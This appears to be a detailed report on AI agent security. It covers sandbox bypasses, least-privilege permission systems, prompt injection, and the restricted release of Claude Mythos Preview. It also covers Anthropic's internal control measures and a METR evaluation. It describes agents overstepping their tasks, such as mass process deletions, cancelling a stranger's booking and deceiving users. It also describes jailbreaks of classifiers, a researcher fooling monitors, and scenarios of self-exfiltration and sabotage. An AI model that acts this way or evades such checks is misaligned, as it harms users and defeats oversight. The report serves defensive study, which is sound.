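Anthropic built the filter that let the files through. The three products also rely on mature isolation software, including gVisor and the hypervisors that run virtual machines, and the engineers say that this software held while their own additions around it failed. They attribute this to the years skilled attackers spent testing the mature tools before anyone had an AI agent, during which the tools' makers fixed what the attackers found. A new filter has had far less scrutiny. Its job may also be harder to define, since it has to tell legitimate uses of a service from illegitimate ones, while a hypervisor has to keep two systems apart.

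Other flaws fit the pattern. Three arose because Claude Code acted on a project's settings, which a stranger could have written, before asking the user whether to trust the project. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* describes two ways around Claude Code's network filter. The researcher Aonan Guan says Anthropic fixed one flaw without announcing it.

In July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM*, researchers at Accomplish AI got Claude out of Cowork's local virtual machine and into files across the host Mac, including credentials. They combined a flaw in Linux, a very mature piece of software, with a connection to the Mac's files that reached far beyond the shared folder. Anthropic closed the researchers' report without a direct fix, but the next version of Cowork ran in the cloud by default.

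Mature software is still probably the better choice, but its good record in these products is weaker evidence of its security than it seems. Attackers usually try the easiest way in, and few need to attack gVisor or a hypervisor while the home-built parts have flaws. If a company repairs its own filters, the older software may face more serious attacks than before.

### What isolation costs

The first version of Cowork ran the whole agent inside the virtual machine, so whenever the machine failed to start, Cowork was unusable and Claude couldn't help the user find out why. Ordinary settings can cause such failures. Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud* lists an error that some Windows users see when their computer saves new content to a second drive.

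Anthropic responded by moving the agent loop, the part of the program that handles the conversation and chooses the next step, out of the virtual machine. Only the code that Claude runs stayed inside, so Claude could respond even when the virtual machine failed. The engineers say this had minimal effect on security, because the virtual machine still restricts the code. But Claude's tools for reading and writing shared files now run directly on the user's computer, behind permission checks in Anthropic's own application. The new design therefore relies more on software that Anthropic built itself, the kind that had failed elsewhere.

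Anthropic also moved local MCP servers out of the virtual machine. These are small add-on programs that Cowork can use to work with other software on the computer. Inside the virtual machine, they were hard to audit and tended to break when it was updated. Some couldn't run there at all, because they needed direct contact with a database or another program on the host. Outside the virtual machine, an add-on can be as powerful as any other program the user installs, and Anthropic left administrators to decide which to allow.

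Isolation also keeps out security software. Many companies run endpoint detection tools, which monitor each computer for signs of an intrusion. These tools detect the virtual machine as a single process and can't monitor what happens inside it. They also miss cloud sessions, which don't run on the company's computers. Administrators can collect logs of what Claude did, but they read these afterwards rather than watching live. Building monitoring into the sandbox partly solves this, but the company then has to rely on the sandbox's maker to show it what the agent is doing.

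The remaining drawback is upkeep. Anthropic's auto mode engineers call sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because each new ability needs configuring and any task that requires the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. Docker, a tool for running containers, doesn't work in Claude Code's sandbox. People who need it exempt its commands from the sandbox, and those commands then run with the user's full access.

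Users tend to loosen limits they find annoying, so a strict limit can protect them less than a looser one they would leave on. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's command-line users had written rules to approve certain commands in advance, and many of those rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission requests.

### Twelve months of growing access

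Customers have been giving Claude more freedom, as have Anthropic's own developers, who now let it work on services it could take down. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracked how long Claude Code works before it stops. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest runs (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, though they shortened somewhat afterwards. The typical run stayed at about 45 seconds. New users let Claude work without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, so some had switched from approving each step to watching for trouble.

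The longest runs grew steadily instead of jumping whenever Anthropic released a new model, which suggests that growing trust mattered as well as ability. A single run can last far longer than 45 minutes. A customer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an agent that worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m.

Safer limits probably encourage companies to grant more access, and Anthropic intends them to. Its engineers write that a tight boundary lets people relax their oversight, and that a hard cap on the damage an agent can do often leads to a decision to deploy. Safety researchers call this effect risk compensation. If better limits cut the average damage per task by 90%, a company could run ten times as many tasks before its expected harm returned to the old level. It would then be no safer than before, though the change might still be worthwhile because the company would also get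 ten times as much work done.

There is little evidence, however, that limits cause the growth in access. Companies also grant more access because the models have become more useful, and many users skip permissions without waiting for a safer way to do it. Without a sandbox, those users would realistically run an agent with no limits, so a sandbox they accept reduces the risk even if it makes them bolder. A company can also decide that no available limit is good enough, as Anthropic did in April 2026 when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release.

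The three designs help less when the agent's job is to work on a live service, and this kind of access has grown most strikingly at Anthropic. In one internal session, Claude tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of containers) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of chips. Auto mode's classifier stopped it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. People may do this better than they answer routine requests, because users reject 39% of the whole plans that Claude presents for approval.

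## Research systems that give an agent only the tools each task needs

In Claude Cowork, the user picks a folder and some connectors, and Claude keeps that access whether the next request is tidying a spreadsheet or answering a customer. Researchers are working on systems that give an agent different tools for each task, and sometimes for each step. The results so far are encouraging, but they come mostly from invented tasks and mostly concern attacks by outsiders, not models with bad aims of their own.

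### An old rule and the confused deputy

The principle of least privilege comes from operating systems, and Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set it out in a 1975 paper on protecting information in computers. The core of an operating system checks each request a program makes to open a file or use the network, and refuses any the program doesn't have permission for. If a photo viewer can open only pictures, a bug in it can't leak the user's tax returns.

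The rule is less helpful when a program needs a permission and someone tricks the program into misusing it. Norm Hardy named this problem the "confused deputy" in 1988. In the standard example, a compiler (a program that turns code into something a computer can run) may write to the folder that holds the company's billing records, because it logs its own use there. A user with no access to that folder asks the compiler to save its output under the name of the billing file, and the compiler overwrites the bills. The system allows this because the compiler has permission to write there, and the system has no way to check whose authority the compiler is using.

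Iyer and Babu (2026) call language-model agents "confused deputies by construction" in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*. An agent acts on the text it reads, and much of that text comes from strangers. If an assistant can send email while it summarises a message, only the model's judgement stops it from following an instruction hidden in that message to forward the whole inbox.

Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, compare the model to an untrusted user and the software around it to the core of an operating system. They examined four popular agents that run on users' own machines. All four mixed trusted instructions with untrusted text and checked file access in software that had the same privileges as the part handling that text. Operating systems have kept what is trusted separate from what is not for decades.

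Agents also misuse their authority when nobody has tricked them. CoSAI (2026), a coalition that works on AI security, describes a consumer agent, built on Claude, that was trying to book a gym class. The agent noticed that the gym's booking service didn't check who owned a reservation, and cancelled a stranger's place. It had permission to use the cancellation function, and the permission didn't specify whose bookings it could cancel. The agent frameworks audited in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) have the same gap. They control which tools an agent can call but, by default, don't check whether each call is allowed.

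### Why an agent's needs are hard to predict

Unlike a phone app, an agent has no fixed purpose from which its maker could list the permissions it needs in advance. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks a browser agent to comment on one item in GitLab, a site where programmers manage projects. The agent needs only to open that item and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the same item, the agent no longer needs to write anything on the site. Someone has to work out the new permissions from a sentence of English, possibly after the agent has read text that an attacker wrote. Clearing the agent's memory first would be safer, but the agent would lose its earlier work.

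People often give agents far more access than a task needs. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, describe a coding assistant connected to GitHub with an old-style access token. It can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository (a project's collection of files) that its user can reach. To summarise the open issues in one repository, it needs only two read-only tools. A token limited to that task would be safer, but it would not let the assistant fix a failing build if the user asked, because that requires writing code.

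Agents that have more tools than they need don't reliably choose the weaker one. Parkinson and colleagues cite tests of 11 agents in 544 scenarios, in which six of the agents picked a more powerful tool than they needed over 30% of the time. Goel (2026) reports a similar result from a much smaller test in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*. An agent based on GPT-5.1 had a task that required only reading and writing files, but it also had a tool that could run any command. It went beyond the task in four of ten runs.

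Even a careful user often can't grant exactly what a task needs. Many services use OAuth, a standard that lets people give an app limited access to an account without sharing their password. According to *Beyond OAuth* (2026), OAuth permissions cover a type of operation, such as making a transfer, but not a specific one, such as paying a plumber $40. Some permissions are fairly narrow, though. One example in *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (2025) lets an agent see only when someone is free, rather than their full calendar.

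The least privilege a task needs can also be ambiguous, a problem that *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examines. Suppose an assistant could schedule a meeting either by reading every detail of its user's calendar or by seeing when everyone in the company is free. Either permission would be enough and neither includes the other, so the principle of least privilege doesn't determine which one to grant.

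### Permissions that are harmless until combined

Checking permissions one at a time misses the dangers that come from combining them. An agent can't leak private files if it has no way to send anything out, and a stranger's message can't make it leak files it can't read. But an agent that can read private data, read untrusted text and contact the outside world may send the data to whoever wrote the text. Security researchers call this combination the "lethal trifecta". In a case that Parkinson and colleagues cite, an instruction planted in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish their contents.

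Taking a permission away after an agent has used it doesn't remove the danger, because the agent may remember what it read. Parkinson and colleagues would therefore treat an agent that has read private data as still holding that data until someone discards the agent's context. This is sensible but inconvenient, since a programmer who wanted an agent to read public comments and then move some private code into a public project would need a special exception.

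Combinations of permissions are harder to see when they are spread across several agents. One agent might have no access to the payroll but be able to approve another agent's request for it. If the two can exchange messages, they can do things together that neither could do alone. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes mapping which agents can influence which others, by sending messages or by writing to something the other reads, and then examining the combined permissions of connected agents. Because the map shows what could happen rather than what is likely to happen, it will also flag many harmless arrangements.

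### Risk-aware causal gating

Iyer and Babu's method, risk-aware causal gating, hides a dangerous tool from the model until the task needs it and a trusted source has authorised its use. Each tool has a contract that lists the facts it requires and produces, its cost, its risk level and any facts that count as authorisation. Searching and reading are low risk, reversible changes such as moving a calendar event are medium risk, and sending, deleting and paying are high risk.

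Before each step, a program outside the model chooses what the model will see:

1. It searches for the sequence of tools that leads from the known facts to the goal with the lowest score.
2. It selects the tools on that path that could run now.
3. It removes any medium-risk or high-risk tool that lacks authorisation.
4. If no tools remain, it offers the safest one that could supply the missing authorisation. If there isn't one, it stops and asks for help.

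The score is the number of tools plus λ times their total risk, where low, medium and high risk count as 0, 1 and 4. The operator chooses λ based on how much extra work is worth doing to avoid risk. Iyer and Babu set it to 2, so one high-risk tool adds 1 + 2 × 4 = 9 points, as much as nine low-risk tools.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to move Thursday's meeting with Dana to Friday, and the assistant's library includes tools for calendars, email and payments. The best path is to search for the event and then update it, which scores 1 + (1 + 2 × 1) = 4. At first the model has access only to the search tool. The search returns the event's ID, which the update tool requires as authorisation, so the update tool appears next. The payment tool never appears because it isn't on the path. If someone has hidden "pay the attached invoice" in the meeting's description, the model may try to follow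 that instruction, but it has no tool for making the payment. If the user had asked the assistant to pay Dana, the payment tool would have stayed hidden until a separate confirmation step.

Iyer and Babu tested the method on 182 invented tasks with a library of 100 tools, 26 of which were medium or high risk. The main test used a simple program instead of a language model. The program obeyed a planted instruction whenever it had the tool to do so.

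| What the agent could see | Risky tools visible per step | Tasks completed | Planted instructions that worked | Tokens of text per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 tools | 26 | 100% | 100% | 29,875 |
| The ten best keyword matches | 2.66 | 100% | 100% | 3,414 |
| Every tool that could run now | 1.51 | 100% | 75% | 2,464 |
| Only tools the task needed next | 0.20 | 100% | 25% | 1,252 |
| The same, with risk gating | 0.18 | 100% | 0% | 1,350 |

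They then repeated the comparison between the last two rows with seven commercial and open models, on the 80 tasks they had designed to make a risky tool tempting. Gating again cut the attack rate from 25% to zero, and the models still completed every task that needed a risky tool. Gating used about 17% more tokens because of the extra authorisation steps.

The zero is true almost by definition, since an agent can't call a tool it doesn't have. The more informative result is that the agents still finished their tasks. But Iyer and Babu wrote the tasks, tools and contracts themselves, so the program always had accurate information about what came next. A real office may use thousands of functions that nobody has described so carefully. Most of the fall in exposure came from showing only the tools needed next, which was the researchers' earlier method. The risk gate mattered on the 20 tasks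 that offered a dangerous shortcut.

Results also depend on λ. At 0.5, the program chose the shortcuts and the gate then blocked them, so success fell to 89%. The attack rate returned to 25% when the researchers let planted text forge an authorisation. Even with the gate intact, the method doesn't control what the agent does with a visible tool, so an assistant that can update events can still update the wrong one.

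### Rules about what each call contains

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) addresses that last weakness with a system whose rules can allow an assistant to update event 312 and no other. A language model writes the rules based on the user's request, and an ordinary program blocks every tool call that no rule allows. As the agent learns more, the language model can propose changes to the rules.

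A solver, a program that settles questions of logic exactly, then compares the old rules with the new ones. The change takes effect automatically only if the new rules allow no call that the old ones didn't. Any other change needs approval.

For Dana's meeting, the first rules might allow the agent to search the calendar and update any event. Once the search finds the meeting, the rules can narrow to that event without anyone's approval. If hidden text causes the language model to add a payment tool, the solver detects that the new rules allow more than the old ones and holds them for approval.

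Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in banking, travel, Slack and office work. Progent cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0%. On a second benchmark, ASB, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%, and most of the attacks that still worked used tools that closely resembled legitimate ones. The agents completed about as many tasks as they had without Progent.

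These figures assume a careless user who approves every change. On AgentDojo, the initial rules cut the attack rate to 2.5% without any later changes, and it fell to zero when a person carefully reviewed the rules. Only 6% of changes needed approval, which seems tolerable, though the number of interruptions depends on how many changes a task involves.

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that decides permissions without relying on the language model. The system looks up which OAuth permissions would cover each call in the agent's plan, then calculates the least powerful set that covers every call. It asks the user for any that are missing, much as a phone does when an app first tries to use the camera, and it never gives the agent the user's credentials. For Dana's meeting, it would ask for permission to edit the calendar but not to make payments.

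The researchers tested MiniScope on requests they generated for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom. It added 1–6% to the running time. When language models chose the permissions instead, commercial models scored 70–83% on finding the smallest set and open models scored 20–34%, at an extra cost of about $0.063 per request. The calculation also showed that six real connectors had more permissions than they needed.

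In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, MiniScope's confirmation rate ranged from 18% to 60%, depending on the type of user. The upper end is worrying because people testing Claude Code quickly stopped reading its requests. MiniScope's permissions are also no finer than OAuth's, so an assistant allowed to edit the calendar can edit every event in it.

These systems are hard to compare because their makers measured different things. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends that tests also count wrongly refused actions, delays and the burden on users. Most offices would turn off a system that blocked a tenth of legitimate work, even if it also blocked every attack.

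### Rate limits and elastic least privilege

A token bucket rate limit gives an agent an initial store of b actions. Each action uses up one, and the store refills at r per minute but never holds more than b. In t minutes, the agent can take at most b + rt actions, the initial store plus the refills. With a store of 20 and a refill of 2 a minute, the limit is 20 + 2 × 60 = 140 actions in an hour.

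If each action can do at most $10 of damage, the agent can do at most $1,400 of damage in that hour, and someone who checks every hour can stop it there. Without those checks, the total keeps growing, since the same bucket allows 86,420 actions in 30 days. A company that runs 50 agents also needs one bucket that they all share, or their combined limit will be 7,000 actions an hour.

This arithmetic doesn't help if a single action can be catastrophic. Deleting the only copy of a customer database takes one action, and so does emailing it to a competitor. In 2026, a Claude model published one harmful software package that ran on 15 systems. Tightening the limit wouldn't solve this, because any limit above zero allows the first action.

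Parkinson and colleagues would use a similar bucket to charge an agent for the access it holds. In their proposal, elastic least privilege, an agent has a small baseline of permissions and can borrow more within bounds that its owner has set. What it borrows has a running cost:

cost per minute = s × the sum of (h × w) over the borrowed permissions

The power of a permission, w, could be 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The factor h rises when the agent has made many recent requests. The factor s rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination, and equals 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the fraction of the combination already present. With one part of the lethal trifecta present, s is 1.5. With two, it is 3, and the system refuses the third part regardless of the remaining budget. Permission to read lasts up to an hour and permission to write up to 20 minutes. If the budget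 runs out, the agent loses every permission it has borrowed.

In a simulated example, the budget is 600 units and refills by 5 units a minute. An agent fixing a build borrows read access to the code for six minutes, then write access for another six. This uses 93 units, whereas borrowing both permissions for 20 minutes at the start would have used 240. In another simulation, planted text sends an agent to collect private code. The agent gains access to eight of the user's 48 private repositories before the budget runs out, but it can't publish any of the code because that would complete the trifecta of private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out.

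The simulations illustrate the arithmetic and are not evidence about how real agents would behave. Parkinson and colleagues leave open whether an agent would request less access if it saw the prices, and it has no natural reason to. The budget limits its access either way, but they point out that this limits exposure rather than harm, since a leak can take seconds. They would therefore forbid irreversible actions or require approval every time. The assistant handling Dana's meeting could get permission to edit the calendar for 20 minutes, but if its owner had forbidden payments, it could not make them however much of its budget remained.

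### A model that wants the forbidden result

Most of the security tests described here concern prompt injection, in which the model is still trying to help its user. Goel's analysis, for instance, assumes agents that are "benign but fallible". Only some of the results apply to a misaligned model, which may work against its user.

Removing a tool has the same effect on a model whose goal is to make a payment as on Iyer and Babu's obedient test program. The program is a fair substitute for such a model because it tries to make a payment whenever it is shown the tool. Zhu and colleagues also treat the model as untrusted. The limits that Parkinson and colleagues propose would hold whatever the model's goals, but only if every route to the outside passes through the system that issues permissions. They consider this their most demanding assumption.

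The attack rates don't carry over to a misaligned model. Removing unneeded tools works well against a planted instruction unrelated to the task, but a misaligned model could pursue something that its permitted tools can reach, or wait for a task that brings the right tool. An assistant with the goal of stealing money could move Dana's meeting as asked, then steal some the next time its user asked it to pay a bill. A rule that fixed the payee and the amount would prevent most such thefts, so limiting the content of each call is probably more valuable against a misaligned model than limiting which tools it has.

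Progent has such limits, but a language model writes the rules that set them. Shi and colleagues assume that this model is honest and sees only the user's request when it writes the first rules. In their main tests, GPT-4o was both the agent and the author of its rules. A misaligned model in both roles could write itself permissive rules, and Progent would enforce them. People can reduce this risk by writing some fixed rules themselves, which Progent applies first.

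MiniScope has a related gap because it starts from the agent's own plan. If the agent adds a payment to the plan, MiniScope will calculate the smallest permission that covers the payment and ask the user to approve it. Preventing an unwanted payment then depends largely on how well the user understands the request. Parkinson and colleagues suggest that the permission system should write these requests using information it has, such as the task and the access requested, and leave out the agent's explanation.

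The gym booking is a useful test case because nobody had planted any instructions. Hiding unneeded tools would have helped only if the task never required a cancellation, and a rate limit would still have let the agent cancel at least one place. A rule letting the agent cancel only its own user's bookings would have prevented the harm, but somebody would have had to think of it. This is an argument for systems that refuse any call they have no rule for.

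### Guidance for developers and deployers

Least privilege is now standard advice. After a meeting in Singapore in May 2026, more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including AI companies and government institutes, agreed on ten non-binding principles for managing agents and put least privilege first. They ask developers to tie permissions to the current task instead of to the agent, decide which actions should always be off limits, and build in rate limits and a check before each tool runs. They ask deployers to adapt the permissions to their own setting, choose which actions need fresh approval, and make sure that agents don't have excessive access to the computers they run on. They want whoever controls the product to enforce its isolation.

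*Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, makes developers responsible for anticipating how people will use their models and for defending those models against prompt injection. It makes deployers responsible for sandboxes, least privilege, monitoring and, where appropriate, logs. It also suggests that agents in riskier uses should never have all three parts of the lethal trifecta. For example, an email agent could read only messages from trusted senders, or write only to approved recipients.

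The Singapore group treats task-by-task permissions as part of the basic principle, whereas the Frontier Model Forum lists them as an open research question. The Forum's caution seems justified, because the evidence comes largely from simulated work and real jobs often repeat. The Forum gives the example of an agent that updates a calendar every day from its user's inbox. If the agent's permissions expired after each run, someone would have to renew them every day. If they never expired, the agent would have standing access to private data while it read messages from strangers. It could also send invitations, which would give it all three parts of the trifecta.

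## The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

Segmented deployment limits who can use an agent, whereas permissions and sandboxes limit what the agent can do for any user. The main example is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and offered only to organisations that look after important software.

### Why Anthropic withheld the model

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, and Anthropic attributes its hacking ability to its strength in coding and reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model found thousands of zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's developers) in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The model could also write exploits (programs that use a flaw to break into a system), often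 without human help. Anthropic feared that unrestricted access would make cyberattacks much more frequent and destructive.

No rule required Anthropic to restrict the release. Anthropic notes in the model's system card that the decision did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. A company in greater need of revenue could have sold the same model to everyone.

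Sceptics suspected that Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities were exaggerated, since OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of tests and GPT-5.5's release had caused no disaster. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), while GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Some sceptics had relied on scores from an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and many of the tests were too easy to separate the two models.

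The index mostly measures how well a model exploits flaws, and Epoch was less sure that Mythos Preview was a jump forward in finding them. In May, 21 notable organisations recorded 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline. But spending on finding flaws had also risen sharply, and older models might have found many of the same ones on the same budget. In curl, a heavily audited code library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch thinks the model's main advantage in this work is that it raises fewer false alarms and identifies serious flaws more accurately.

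These findings support withholding the model more strongly than they support the idea that its chosen users had something irreplaceable. Defenders can fix a flaw without the exploit an attacker needs, although a working exploit does prove that the flaw is real.

### Who received it

Anthropic shared the model through Project Glasswing, whose launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations received access. They could use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic committed up to $100m in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million tokens of output. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's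 security requirements first.

*Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* (Jungco, 2026) reports that members of a private online community that seeks out unreleased models began using Mythos Preview without authorization on the day it was announced. They reportedly got in partly through the access of someone who worked for one of Anthropic's contractors, and gave Bloomberg a live demonstration. Anthropic said in April that it was investigating and had found no evidence that the activity had spread beyond the contractor's systems.

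A restricted release therefore depends on the security of every organisation with a login, including contractors who are not partners. Suppose each one has a 1% chance per month of letting an outsider in. With 50 organisations, the chance that at least one does so in a given month is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. With 200, it is about 87%. Such unauthorised access is less serious than the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that define it, because Mythos Preview runs on servers that Anthropic and its cloud partners control, so they can cut off an intruder once they notice one.

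### Flaws found and flaws fixed

The May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software. Anthropic had also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, which often depend on volunteers for repairs. Far fewer flaws reached the end of that process than the beginning:

| Stage, as of 22 May 2026 | Serious open-source flaws |
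|---|---|
| Mythos Preview flagged them | 6,202 |
| People checked them | 1,752 |
| The checkers confirmed them as serious | 1,094 |
| Anthropic reported them to maintainers | 530 |
| Maintainers fixed them | 75 |

The 530 include some that maintainers had asked to receive unchecked. The number of fixes is low partly because maintainers normally have 90 days to fix a flaw before it becomes public, and Anthropic may have missed some repairs. But several maintainers said they were overloaded, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

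Even if all 75 fixes came after the April announcement, the pace was only about 12 a week. Anthropic expected its scan to yield nearly 3,900 serious flaws, which would take more than six years to fix at that pace. The pace should improve, but defenders may not have long. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards.

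Companies can move faster when fixing their own code. Customers of Claude Security, a product for scanning software, fixed over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that anyone could buy. For open-source software, more people to check and repair flaws would probably have helped more than a better model for finding them.

### Fable 5 and the switch to a weaker model

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Glasswing members received Claude Mythos 5, the same model without the cybersecurity safeguards. Fable's classifiers screen for requests involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers). Claude Opus 4.8 answers any request they flag. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and that it had deliberately set the classifiers to catch some harmless requests. thezvi described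 the range of biology questions affected as "sometimes comically" broad in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

Anthropic chose which organisations to trust with Mythos Preview, whereas Fable relies on a classifier that screens every request, which a user may be able to evade with a prompt known as a jailbreak. Participants in a bug bounty found no universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour, in over 1,000 hours of testing, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test.

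A week before the launch, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built the safeguards such a release would need. The company had doubled the staff working on the problem in the previous month, so the work may have been finished in time, but outsiders could fairly wonder whether the standard had changed.

Three days after the launch, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had got Fable to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including the defenders in Glasswing. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objects that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a model with hundreds of millions of users.

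Anthropic later found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Fable returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupts harmless coding more often. The episode shows a practical limit of segmented deployment, since a company can divide its users only by things it can check. Anthropic could tell whether a customer belonged to an approved organisation, but not the user's nationality.

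### What the restriction cost

The public waited nine weeks for a model of this class, and most of the uses they missed were unrelated to hacking. Anthropic says Mythos 5 helped the company's protein designers do parts of their work about ten times faster. Biologists outside the company waited longer than other users because Fable initially sent most of their requests to Opus 4.8.

The restricted release also left out many defenders. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, about a thousand times as many as the roughly 200 organisations in Glasswing after it expanded. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* calls the original scheme a "differential access program" for a few major technology companies. Small firms with unusual software had to rely on public models, though Epoch's review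 suggests that these were already good at finding flaws. In October, Anthropic introduced three tiers of access that security teams can apply for, and moved Glasswing's members into one of them.

These drawbacks seem modest for a nine-week delay. They would have been much harder to justify if the restriction had lasted for years, especially once rivals were selling something similar.

### Misuse by people and misalignment in the model

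Project Glasswing mainly addresses misuse, where people use the model to do harm. It does less about a misaligned model. Fewer outside users mean fewer runs in which the model could do harm on its own initiative, and Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) treats the remaining danger from outside use as small enough to leave out of its analysis. But the remaining runs are in sensitive places. Anthropic estimates that a major attack on most of the partners added in June could affect more than 100 million people. A misaligned model would have a good opportunity to hide or add flaws there, and vetting the partners would not remove that opportunity.

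Fable's classifiers could stop some misaligned behavior because they examine the model's output as well as the user's request. They might block an agent that started hacking without being asked, but they would be less useful against one that deleted the wrong files or lied about its work. Mythos 5 lacks the cybersecurity classifiers, and in a British test that July it attacked a real software project.

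### Use inside Anthropic

Restricting outside customers' access does not limit the developer's own use. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview widely on 24 February, six weeks before the public announcement. For the first time, the company had spent 24 hours reviewing a model's alignment before letting staff use it, to make sure it wouldn't damage internal systems. Staff have since used the model to write code, generate data and carry out long tasks, sometimes with little human involvement.

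Anthropic's risk update describes six ways the model's actions could lead to serious harm later. The model could do poor safety research on purpose, sabotage particular experiments, plant backdoors in code, corrupt the training data of future models, copy itself to an outside server, or run an unauthorised copy of itself inside the company. Anthropic concedes that Mythos Preview has the opportunity to do most of these things, and that limits on its access cannot rule out any of them. It still puts the overall risk at "very low, but higher than for previous models", mainly because it found no sign of hidden goals and thinks the model would struggle to conceal them.

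Mythos Preview has no permission to manage access controls, and a second employee must approve requests for access to the weights. A cap on outgoing data also slows any theft. At 10 megabytes a second, for example, copying two terabytes would take more than two days. The most autonomous agents run either in a sandbox or under a classifier that can block their actions, but Anthropic thinks the model could probably bypass at least one of the two. A limit can also provoke the behaviour it is meant to prevent. Anthropic considers it somewhat plausible that the model would start an unauthorised copy of itself to get around a permission or rate limit that was delaying its task.

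Anthropic therefore relies heavily on checking records of what the model has done. Part of its argument is that a model willing to attack would probably do so more than once, which gives the monitors another chance. Suppose the model has n good opportunities and takes each one independently with probability p. The chance of exactly one attack is

n × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

The chance that the model attacks exactly once is highest when p = 1/n, where it is about 37% for large n. So at least 63% of the time, the model attacks either never or more than once.

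That figure includes the cases where the model never attacks, so it is less reassuring than it seems. When p = 1/n, the chances of no attack, one attack and several attacks are about 37%, 37% and 26%. If the model attacks at all, there is a 58% chance that it attacks only once, and that chance is higher for a model that attacks less often. The argument works well for a reckless model that often oversteps, but not for a patient one.

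### METR's Frontier Risk Report

In early 2026, METR, an outside non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, had a rare chance to examine this kind of internal use at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the companies shared their most capable internal models and private information about how those models were used. METR studied what the agents could do, whether they would attempt something harmful, and whether safeguards would stop them. It published its Frontier Risk Report in May.

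METR measured ability with six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. When progress was easy to check, agents could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

As evidence of what agents would attempt, METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 incidents in which they clearly acted against their users' intentions. Of these, 24 came from public documents, 18 from METR's own tests and two from companies that shared them anonymously. In 25, the agent both overstepped its task and deceived someone. In five, it took steps that might have fooled a user who looked more closely. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence in its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case.

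These incidents are not a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate how often agents misbehave. Anthropic's models account for 21 of the 24 public cases, but that may only reflect how much Anthropic publishes. METR cannot rule out much worse incidents that companies missed or didn't report.

To test the safeguards, a METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misaligned model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) adds that agents there had broad permissions and that some cloud jobs were not monitored. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had been reading the researcher's notes. Current models have to write out their reasoning on hard problems, so an AI would struggle to plan the same attack unseen.

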